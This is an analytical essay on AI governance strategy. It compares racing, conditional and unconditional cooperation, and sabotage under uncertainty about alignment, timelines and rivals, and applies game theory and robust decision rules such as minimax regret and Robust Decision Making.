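# Cooperative and unilateral strategies for managing advanced AI: which hold up across uncertain futures

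## Cooperative and unilateral strategies for advanced AI

Governments and AI companies have a range of plans for avoiding a catastrophe during the development of very capable AI. Most debate about these plans concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Those who take the prospect seriously worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. They also worry that people might fight a war over the technology, or that one state or company might use it to dominate the rest.

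A government or laboratory that believes superintelligence may be near can seek limits that also bind its rivals, or it can seek a lead over them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the United States as choosing between a US-led project to gain the advantage and a system of joint control that includes China. A cooperative strategy depends on rivals accepting shared limits, rules or benefits. A single actor or alliance can carry out a unilateral strategy without its rivals' consent, most often by getting ahead of them. The best-known unilateral strategy is racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible to be first and sacrificing some safety to do so.

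### The range of strategies

Shared safety rules require the least from rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that states could agree on mandatory safety testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities without limiting how capable the systems become.

A verified joint slowdown does set a ceiling. States agree to hold back for years and use verification to check whether each party is keeping the agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends such a slowdown, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that might last for decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want the world to build the monitoring and legal machinery first, as an "off switch", and later use it to halt frontier development. A joint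 international project goes further, since rivals would do the dangerous work together in one place. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium like this in 2023.

On the unilateral side, an alliance can try to keep its lead in AI and offer outsiders a share of the benefits if they accept its terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to reach "robust military superiority". In a national crash programme, one state concentrates its resources on developing advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024, and that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The remaining option is sabotage. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have described a standoff in which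 states hold each other back by threatening to disable any project that comes too close to superintelligence. Sabotage needs nobody's consent, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count it as racing because it slows both sides down.

A unilateral plan can slow AI development as well as speed it up, because a laboratory or a state can pause without anyone else's agreement. The standard objection is that a rival will race on to overtake whoever pauses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation in its model, with the leader pausing for fear of catastrophe while the laggard continues. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

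Many plans combine cooperative and unilateral strategies. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks four plans by the political will each requires. Plan A uses strong international cooperation to gain ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Plans B and C require someone to be ahead, but they use the lead to gain time for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also urge the US government to work on safety both alone and with others.

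### Four uncertainties

A worked example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the choice can depend on a few guesses. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would then build, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance. If it put the chance of losing control at 30% instead, it should hold back. The answer can also change if the state considers Chinese dominance bad but better than extinction.

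The first guess in that example is about alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Building such an AI first matters a lot if alignment is easy, but little if it is very hard, because the first developer would lose control of the AI anyway. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligence in the near term. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races, and cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Such surveys collect opinions about systems that do not exist yet, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody can have decisive evidence until systems are capable enough to provide it.

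Another dispute is whether slowing down helps. Some advocates of speed argue that alignment research advances mostly by studying more capable systems and using them as researchers, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

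Timelines, or estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level of capability, matter for cooperative strategies because agreements and the systems for verifying them take years to build. They also matter for unilateral strategies because a lead gained now may not last if superintelligence is thirty years away.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the slow end. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in April and May. Respondents forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is a weaker milestone than superintelligence, but the survey's definition was demanding. A commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the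 useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They use a different definition, which 80,000 Hours thinks is too strict because it requires general robotic skills, where progress lags, and too loose because it leaves out the ability to complete long projects or reach new scientific insights.

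The AI Futures Project, the research nonprofit behind *AI 2040*, forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the year before. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of the three forecasters was more cautious and gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. The later update's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point.

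These differences in definition explain some of the spread, though surely not all of it. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the US and China. A superintelligence would presumably pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AGI, and 2030 is twenty years before the institute's median expert expects any system to pass. The 2030 date belongs to a scenario, however, so it is not quite a forecast. There is some evidence that the panel's short-run expectations were too slow. The experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But that result measures coding, and the dispute is about how far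 coding ability is from competence in every office profession. Forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that in 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

It is also unclear whether rivals would reciprocate cooperation, since sources differ on whether China is racing. The American Enterprise Institute points to the head of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in Chinese rhetoric or spending for the view that China was racing to AGI. The AI Futures Project had imagined Beijing merging its AI projects by mid-2026 and now thinks this has probably not happened, though it warns that its members are not experts on China. Rendall and colleagues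 wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". Observers in Beijing could in turn cite the American AI Action Plan of 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, as evidence that the United States is racing.

A rival's behaviour also depends partly on one's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races because it expects its rival to race may bring about the race it feared. Conditional cooperation is meant to use this dependence by having each side hold back only as long as it can confirm that the other is doing the same.

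The last uncertainty is whether being first gives a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, used it to mean a lead that allows "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would confer such a lead, and compares it to nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a jump in military power so sudden that other states could neither keep up nor intervene in time. The jump would also have to defeat those states' nuclear deterrents, because a country that can still retaliate is not fully dominated.

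Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI capability were numbered in successive levels, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, and a one-level lead might not be decisive. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's leading models are about seven months behind the American ones. Rivals can also close a gap by theft. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five keeps out the best-resourced state spies.

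The main reply is that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such a loop would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result, in which case no state holds the advantage. They admit that none of this is conclusive. If the advantage is modest, a country can recover from losing the race, and the case for racing is much less urgent.

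### Two games

Much of the literature reduces these uncertainties to a game between two players, A and B, who each choose to hold back or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative, and their ranking matters most.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to represent how advocates of racing see the situation:

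| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

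In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if it will not. These are Katzke and Futerman's numbers:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable outcomes, and A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B will hold back, as A estimates it. Holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10 to A. If it were worth only 3, A would need to think B more likely than not to hold back.

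Which game describes AI depends on the uncertainties above. Racing against a rival that holds back has a high payoff if alignment is easy and being first brings dominance, and a low one if the winner is likely to lose control of the AI it has built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore revise the first table. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but racing alone now ties with mutual restraint at 3, so racing is still never the worse choice in their table. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that A's choice influences B's, which the table does not include.

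### Graceful failure

Any of these strategies can fail, and some failures are much worse than others. A failure is graceful if someone notices it in time, it does limited damage, and it leaves other options open. For example, a car tyre with a slow puncture loses its air over several days, so a driver who sees the warning light still has time to reach a garage. A tyre that bursts at motorway speed may leave the driver no time to react.

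An AI strategy should be judged by where it leaves each party if it fails. Agreements are vulnerable to breakout, in which a party leaves or cheats to gain a lead before the others can respond. The danger depends largely on how quickly the others would find out and how far behind they would then be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its treaty would give up the American technological lead, a loss that would matter more if the treaty later collapsed. In a crash programme, developers could discover too late that they cannot control their own systems, or discover it in time but feel unable to stop because a rival is close behind. Barnett and Scher include among their open research questions how a US national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, and how it might then change course.

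## What makes a strategy robust

A strategy is robust if it performs acceptably, by a stated measure, across many plausible futures. Choosing that measure is much of the difficulty. A government may want to get the best average result, avoid the worst disaster, or never fall far short of the best it could have done. Decision theorists have turned each of these aims into a rule, and the rules can lead to different AI strategies given the same facts.

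### Four decision rules

Suppose a state must choose among three strategies without knowing which of four futures it faces. It can race, cooperate conditionally, or cooperate unconditionally, holding back no matter what its rival does. Alignment may be easy or hard, and in either case the rival may reciprocate, keeping to shared limits if the state does, or defect, racing or cheating regardless. The table uses invented scores, from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best.

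| | Easy, rival reciprocates | Easy, rival defects | Hard, rival reciprocates | Hard, rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperation** | 80 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| **Racing** | 85 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| **Conditional cooperation** | 78 | 50 | 60 | 8 |

Racing does well if alignment is easy and terribly if it is hard, because the state loses control of what it builds. Unconditional cooperation works with a rival that reciprocates, but a defector can exploit it. Conditional cooperation does slightly worse than unconditional cooperation with a rival that reciprocates, because checking on the rival takes resources and sometimes raises false alarms. When alignment is easy, it loses less to a defector, because the state notices the defection and responds. No strategy works well if alignment is hard and the rival races anyway.

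In the formulas that follow, *V*(*s*, *f*) is the score of strategy *s* in future *f*.

Expected value is the average score, with each future weighted by its probability *p*(*f*):

EV(*s*) = Σ *p*(*f*) × *V*(*s*, *f*), summed over all futures *f*

The state chooses the strategy with the highest expected value. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to reciprocate or defect, and it assigns probability *e* to alignment being easy. Racing averages 77.5 if alignment is easy and 5 if it is hard, so its expected value is 5 + 72.5*e*. The same calculation gives 34 + 30*e* for conditional cooperation and 40 + 10*e* for unconditional cooperation. Racing is best if *e* is above about 68%, conditional cooperation between 30% and 68%, and unconditional cooperation below 30%.

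Maximin needs no probabilities. The state looks up the worst score of each strategy and chooses the strategy whose worst score is highest:

choose the *s* with the largest value of min *V*(*s*, *f*) over all *f*

If strategies are judged only by their worst scores, the state should cooperate unconditionally, because the worst score is 10 for unconditional cooperation, 8 for conditional cooperation and 5 for racing. The two-point difference between the two kinds of cooperation comes from a future that is a disaster either way. This comparison leaves out the 30 points by which conditional cooperation is better against a defector when alignment is easy.

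Minimax regret also does without probabilities, but it compares each strategy with what the state could have achieved. Regret is the gap between a strategy's score in a given future and the best score available there:

*R*(*s*, *f*) = max *V*(*s*′, *f*) over all strategies *s*′, minus *V*(*s*, *f*)

The state then chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Easy, rival reciprocates | Easy, rival defects | Hard, rival reciprocates | Hard, rival defects | Largest |
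|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperation** | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Racing** | 0 | 0 | 65 | 5 | 65 |
| **Conditional cooperation** | 7 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Conditional cooperation is easily the most robust strategy because it is never very far from the best one, although it is not the best in any of the four futures.

The last rule is satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon used for looking for an option that is good enough. The state sets a threshold *t* and counts the futures in which each strategy reaches it:

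*N*(*s*) = the number of futures *f* in which *V*(*s*, *f*) ≥ *t*

With a threshold of 50, conditional cooperation passes in three futures and the other two strategies pass in two each. But this ranking depends heavily on the threshold. At 10, unconditional cooperation passes in all four futures and comes first. At 70, conditional cooperation passes in only one and comes last.

### Why the rules disagree

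Researchers on water supply and flood protection found that different measures of robustness gave different rankings of the same projects. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains these disagreements by breaking each measure into three steps. First, the analyst decides whether to keep the raw scores, turn them into regrets or mark them as pass or fail. The analyst then selects which futures to count, such as all of them or only the worst. Finally, if more than one number is left, the analyst combines them, often by averaging.

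Maximin and minimax regret both judge a plan by its worst case, but maximin uses raw scores and minimax regret uses regrets. This difference can greatly change how plans rank. McPhail and colleagues compared 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide, in Australia, across 125 scenarios of future climate. The two measures ranked 46% of the pairs of plans in the same order, which is no better than chance. When the researchers compared 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, the two measures agreed on 98% of the pairs for flood protection.

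Measures of robustness tend to agree when one option is better than another in nearly every future, and they can disagree when each option is better in some. In the invented table, no strategy beats another in all four futures. Unconditional cooperation outscores conditional cooperation by 2, 10 and 2 points in three futures and falls 30 points behind in the fourth. Whether three small advantages outweigh one large disadvantage depends on what the state cares about, so more data about AI would not settle it.

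McPhail and colleagues advise choosing the measure to fit the decision. A pass-or-fail measure suits a hard constraint, such as a city that must not run out of water. Regret suits planners who also worry about spending too much on reservoirs nobody needs. The more severe the consequences of failure, the more weight the bad futures should get. Someone who considers any appreciable risk of losing control of AI unacceptable is treating it as a hard constraint. Regret is a better fit for someone who fears both losing control and needlessly handing the lead to a rival, because it accounts for both mistakes.

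### Robust Decision Making

A real decision has many more than four possible futures. The best-known method for handling them is Robust Decision Making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of RAND, an American research institute, set out for long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They designed it for deep uncertainty, which means that analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results.

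The analysts begin by listing the actions the decision-makers could take, the uncertain factors outside their control, the possible relationships between actions and outcomes, and the standards by which different people would judge success. For AI, the uncertain factors would include alignment difficulty and timelines, and the standards might include human survival, national security and economic growth.

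A computer model then combines these lists into hundreds or millions of scenarios, each pairing one strategy with one future. The model does not have to predict which future will happen. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that turns out to matter, because an analyst can later remove any that look absurd.

Next, the analysts propose a strategy and have the computer search for futures in which it fails, usually meaning that its regret is high. They revise the strategy to deal with those failures, then search again. At the end, the decision-makers have a strategy and a description of the futures in which it still does badly, and they must decide whether to accept that risk.

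Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development. They tested and rejected a series of candidate strategies, and found that no fixed strategy was robust. The strategy they arrived at sets ten-year targets for environmental performance and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost becomes too high. It performed well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures and under four value systems. They then asked a group of RAND experts, standing in for the various interests, to think up surprises, and tested the strategy against them. They presented this work as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations.

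Robust strategies are often adaptive: they change in response to new information. Assumption-Based Planning, a RAND method, gives such strategies three parts: actions to shape the future, hedges in case it turns out badly, and signposts that show when to change course. Conditional cooperation is adaptive, and its signpost is evidence that the rival is cheating. It works only if that evidence arrives early enough to act on.

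To illustrate one round of the method with the invented table, suppose the analysts start with unconditional cooperation. They search for the future where its regret is highest and find a regret of 50 when alignment is easy and the rival defects. They add monitoring and a plan to respond to defection, which turns the strategy into conditional cooperation and reduces that regret to 20. No strategy on the list scores above 10 when alignment is hard and the rival defects, so the analysts would still want a better one for that future. They would have to devise it themselves, because a computer search through the existing strategies cannot produce a new one.

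### Choosing the futures and the strategies

Adding a new strategy can change the ranking of the old ones. Suppose the analysts add sabotage of the rival's AI projects, with invented scores of 30, 30, 5 and 60 across the four futures. Sabotage does well only in the last, where it stops a rival from racing into disaster. The best available score in that future rises from 10 to 60, so every other strategy now has a large regret there. The largest regret of conditional cooperation rises from 20 to 52, while unconditional cooperation's stays at 50. The state should now cooperate unconditionally, although none of the original scores have changed and sabotage, with a largest regret of 65, ranks below both forms of cooperation.

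Maximin similarly depends on the list of futures. If the analysts leave out the future in which alignment is hard and the rival defects, the worst scores become 20 for unconditional cooperation, 5 for racing and 50 for conditional cooperation, so the state should cooperate conditionally. Whoever writes the list can therefore strongly influence the answer, and because the AI debate is so polarised, each side is obviously tempted to leave out the future that best supports the other's case.

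The statistician L. J. Savage, whose work underlies the regret rule, knew that worst-case rules had faults. Lempert and colleagues report that he noted that in a group the rule doesn't account for how many people hold a view, that participants can manipulate it by lying about the weight they give to different futures, and that it can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. To address these faults, Lempert and colleagues use a very large and varied set of futures, involve people who disagree, and say openly where the chosen strategy fails. This helps guard against careless or biased lists of futures, but someone still has to decide which futures are plausible.

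### When the rival responds

Robust Decision Making treats the uncertain future as outside the decision-maker's control. That is reasonable for rainfall, which does not depend on a city's reservoir plans, but much less so for a rival state, whose behaviour depends partly on what the decision-maker does.

The earlier calculation assumed the rival had a 50% chance of reciprocating, regardless of what the state did. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that the rival reciprocates 70% of the time if the state cooperates conditionally and 10% of the time if the state races. Conditional cooperation is then worth 44.4 + 25.2*e* and racing 5 + 66.5*e*, so racing is better only if easy alignment is more than about 95% likely, up from 68% in the earlier calculation.

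The rival's behavior may also depend only weakly on the state's. If the rival has only a 10% chance of reciprocating, regardless of what the state does, racing is the best of the three strategies when the chance of easy alignment is above about 30%. The case for cooperation therefore depends on how strongly rivals respond to restraint.

Uncertainty about AI may affect how rivals behave. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. If rival states behave the same way, uncertainty about how hard alignment is will make them less likely to reciprocate. The two uncertainties in the table would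 then be linked, so it would be wrong to assign their probabilities separately.

An analyst could model the rival as a second player, as game theorists do, or give each strategy its own probabilities, as in the calculation above. Both methods require a theory of how the rival decides, and people disagree about that.

### Does deep uncertainty defeat expected value?

Some proponents of robust methods think expected-value calculations are of little use for problems like this. Lempert and colleagues argue that assigning probabilities to scenarios helps only if the probabilities rest on solid information, and that subjective estimates are a poor way to express what people know when many uncertainties depend on one another. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* makes a similar argument and extends it to methods that need an agreed model and an agreed set of values before they can start.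 In practice, if several parties must first agree on the probabilities, they may never get as far as discussing what to do.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that nobody can avoid using probabilities. A state that chooses conditional cooperation over racing in the original example is in effect betting that easy alignment is less than 68% likely, even if it never writes down a number. Savage himself proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. Rules that ignore probability can also lead to absurd choices. Under maximin, the state would cooperate unconditionally to gain two points in the worst future, even if that future had a one-in-a-million chance.

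Daniel Ellsberg published the standard counterexample to Savage's conditions in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they consider red more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Bayesians usually regard these preferences as a mistake. Others think it reasonable to dislike bets whose odds are unknown, and the odds of controlling a superintelligence are almost entirely unknown.

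In practice, the two camps are closer than this suggests. Lempert and colleagues allow probabilities late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties still matter, and recommend asking how different those probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. A Bayesian can ask the same question, and the 68% threshold is one such answer. McPhail and colleagues mention a 2007 comparison by Lempert and Collins in which expected utility, the precautionary principle and a regret-based version of Robust Decision Making all gave similar results.

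A threshold helps show where people disagree about AI, but it may not bring them closer together. If racing ends in catastrophe exactly when alignment is hard, as is roughly true in the invented scores, then Roussel and colleagues' assumption of a 15% risk of catastrophe for a racing state implies an 85% chance that alignment is easy. At that probability, racing has the highest expected value when a rival is as likely to defect as not. Barnett and Scher, who see loss of control as the default outcome, would presumably put the chance of easy alignment below 50%, where racing has the lowest expected value of the three strategies. A Bayesian would still tell each of them to act on their best estimate. But governments that have to sign the same agreement need a strategy that people with either estimate can accept, and I think the case for robust methods is strongest there.

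### Playing to your outs

People who think disaster is the most likely outcome sometimes plan only for the futures in which success is still possible, rather than for the average or worst case. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes this idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage. The better strategy is to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if one of them will be drawn, however unlikely that is.

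Ladish was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had argued that humanity was very likely doomed and should try to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky meant that people should work to raise the odds of survival, even from a very low level. Ladish considers his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and prefers his own name for it because it is less demoralising.

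A planner can safely ignore a future in which every strategy scores the same, because it cannot affect which strategy has the highest expected value. But it is dangerous to ignore futures that are hopeless only under the planner's own favoured strategy. An advocate of racing might say that if alignment is hard, everyone is doomed anyway, so the state should plan for easy alignment. If we remove both hard futures from the original table and assume a rival as likely to reciprocate as not, racing averages 77.5, conditional cooperation 64 and unconditional cooperation 50. But the two kinds of cooperation scored 60 and 70 when alignment was hard and the rival reciprocated, so that future was hopeless only for a state that raced.

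The same reasoning can support a halt. Someone nearly certain that alignment is hard will expect a good outcome only if rivals agree to hold back. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, whose author does not speak for MIRI, explains MIRI's campaign to stop AGI research in this way. On that account, MIRI expects the campaign to fail but pursues it because every alternative looks worse.

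Critics object that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI development could go well. Someone who gambles everything on one out may destroy others they never noticed, and loses the value of keeping options open. For instance, a drastic plan to buy time may look rational only because the planner assumes nobody else will find a solution. Ordinary careful play would also do better if the situation is less dire than it seems.

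Ladish accepts part of this. He warns against "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their plan depends on them, and says that anyone without a real way to succeed should spend their time looking for one. He also rejects violent or reckless plans as unlikely to work. But he thinks it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably not be ready in time.

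Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that some decision-makers define failure as missing a rare chance to overturn the existing order, and care most about the few futures with very large gains. Robust methods may have little appeal for them. A state that believes it is losing the AI race could reason this way, so its rival should be wary of assuming that it will choose the cautious strategy.

### Use in AI governance

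Researchers have recommended these methods for AI governance more often than they have used them. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include too little on how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. He presents Robust Decision Making as an alternative to planning around contested forecasts, but he uses it to argue for a new institution and does not simulate rival strategies.

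The institution would be a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and participants might post bonds, forfeited if they failed to act. Mengesha designed this for crises. It would not by itself restrain a race, but it would give each participant some information about how the others intend to respond, which a table with fixed columns leaves out.

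*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series, explains how AI governance researchers could use simulation models to search for robust policies. The second part proposes modeling how governments, companies and other groups interact, then testing policies across thousands of scenarios. It is a research proposal and has no results for cooperation or racing. A heat map that rates AI strategies scenario by scenario resembles the table of scores used here, but it lacks the repeated computer search for failures that defines Robust Decision Making. To apply the full method, researchers would need to model how rivals respond to each other's restraint and test the strategies under several competing versions of that model.

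## What happens when each strategy fails

Many arguments for and against seeking a lead in AI compare the damage each plan would do if its assumptions proved false. To judge such an argument, it helps to identify the assumption it depends on most and check how much of the argument still holds without it.

### The case for a lead

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for a lead in AI in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares its effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when better sensors and guided weapons let a US-led coalition destroy an Iraqi army of similar size in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,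 even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its weapons before it used them. He also thinks China could catch up, because in a decade it has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and because American laboratories guard their algorithms poorly.

Aschenbrenner is especially worried about losing such a race because the result could be permanent. Coups and revolts have always threatened dictators, but a ruler with a robotic army programmed to obey him would have little to fear from either. Aschenbrenner says he does not know whether Western values or any others are the right ones, so he wants a world where societies can still experiment and correct their mistakes.

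He also wants a lead for safety. If developers discover a danger in the middle of an intelligence explosion, he thinks they may need to delay for six months or use much of their computing power for alignment research. They could do this with a two-year lead, but with only two months they would almost certainly continue, fearing that China would not stop.

Amodei, who by 2026 was calling for the industry to slow down, explained in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how his coalition of democracies would work. Its members would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, and admit more countries until its remaining adversaries did better by accepting its terms than by competing. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies' dominance at the end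 of the Cold War would last.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* makes a case for unilateral action that does not depend on rivalry between states. He assumes that many groups will eventually be able to build a superintelligence and that one badly aligned system could kill everyone. A careful developer who refrained from building one would save nobody, because a less careful developer would build it later. He concludes that someone must use an AI they can control to perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, though he said it was not the act he would actually choose. A year later he was calling for an international moratorium instead, and Katzke and Futerman quote him as willing to enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres.

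### Cheating and bad governments

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful because a country could too easily break out of it. He contrasts such a treaty with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads. Neither could gain much by secretly building more, since the other could still destroy it. If both had disarmed completely, either could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building a handful of bombs. A ban on superintelligence would carry the same risk if a lead of a few months were decisive.

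Cooperation fails worst when one party cheats in secret. Even Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which is broadly sympathetic to agreements between great powers, concedes that a state might be able to secretly amass the technology for a breakaway.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rivals could observe without access to the site. They admit that hiding a project would become easier if developers could spread training over many locations or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The objection that a party could cheat on a treaty is therefore weakest in the treaty's early years and grows stronger with time. If researchers have learned to align superintelligence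 before the treaty breaks down, its collapse does much less harm.

An agreement can also do damage even if it holds. A treaty that shares AI's benefits with every government gives dictators better tools for watching and controlling their people. A body strong enough to coerce a superpower would also be a target for capture. Forethought recognises this problem but thinks a jointly designed AI enforcer might resist capture better than a human one.

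The objection about entrenching bad governments also applies to some plans that rely on a lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States, once it is clearly winning, to offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits if China accepts safety rules. That would leave the Chinese government in power with advanced AI. His plan avoids the objection only if the United States attaches political conditions or overthrows the Chinese government.

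### War, loss of control and tyranny at home

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing, mainly that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They then try to show that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

The first danger Katzke and Futerman identify is war. A state that sees its rival building something that will neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks, or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, in the hope that the fighting would not escalate. The leader could escape this danger if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unrealistic at the necessary scale.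 The only other way to avoid an attack is for the rival to believe it has a good chance of winning, and in a race that close the leader has no time to spare for safety. Better security would stop spies from stealing the technology and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

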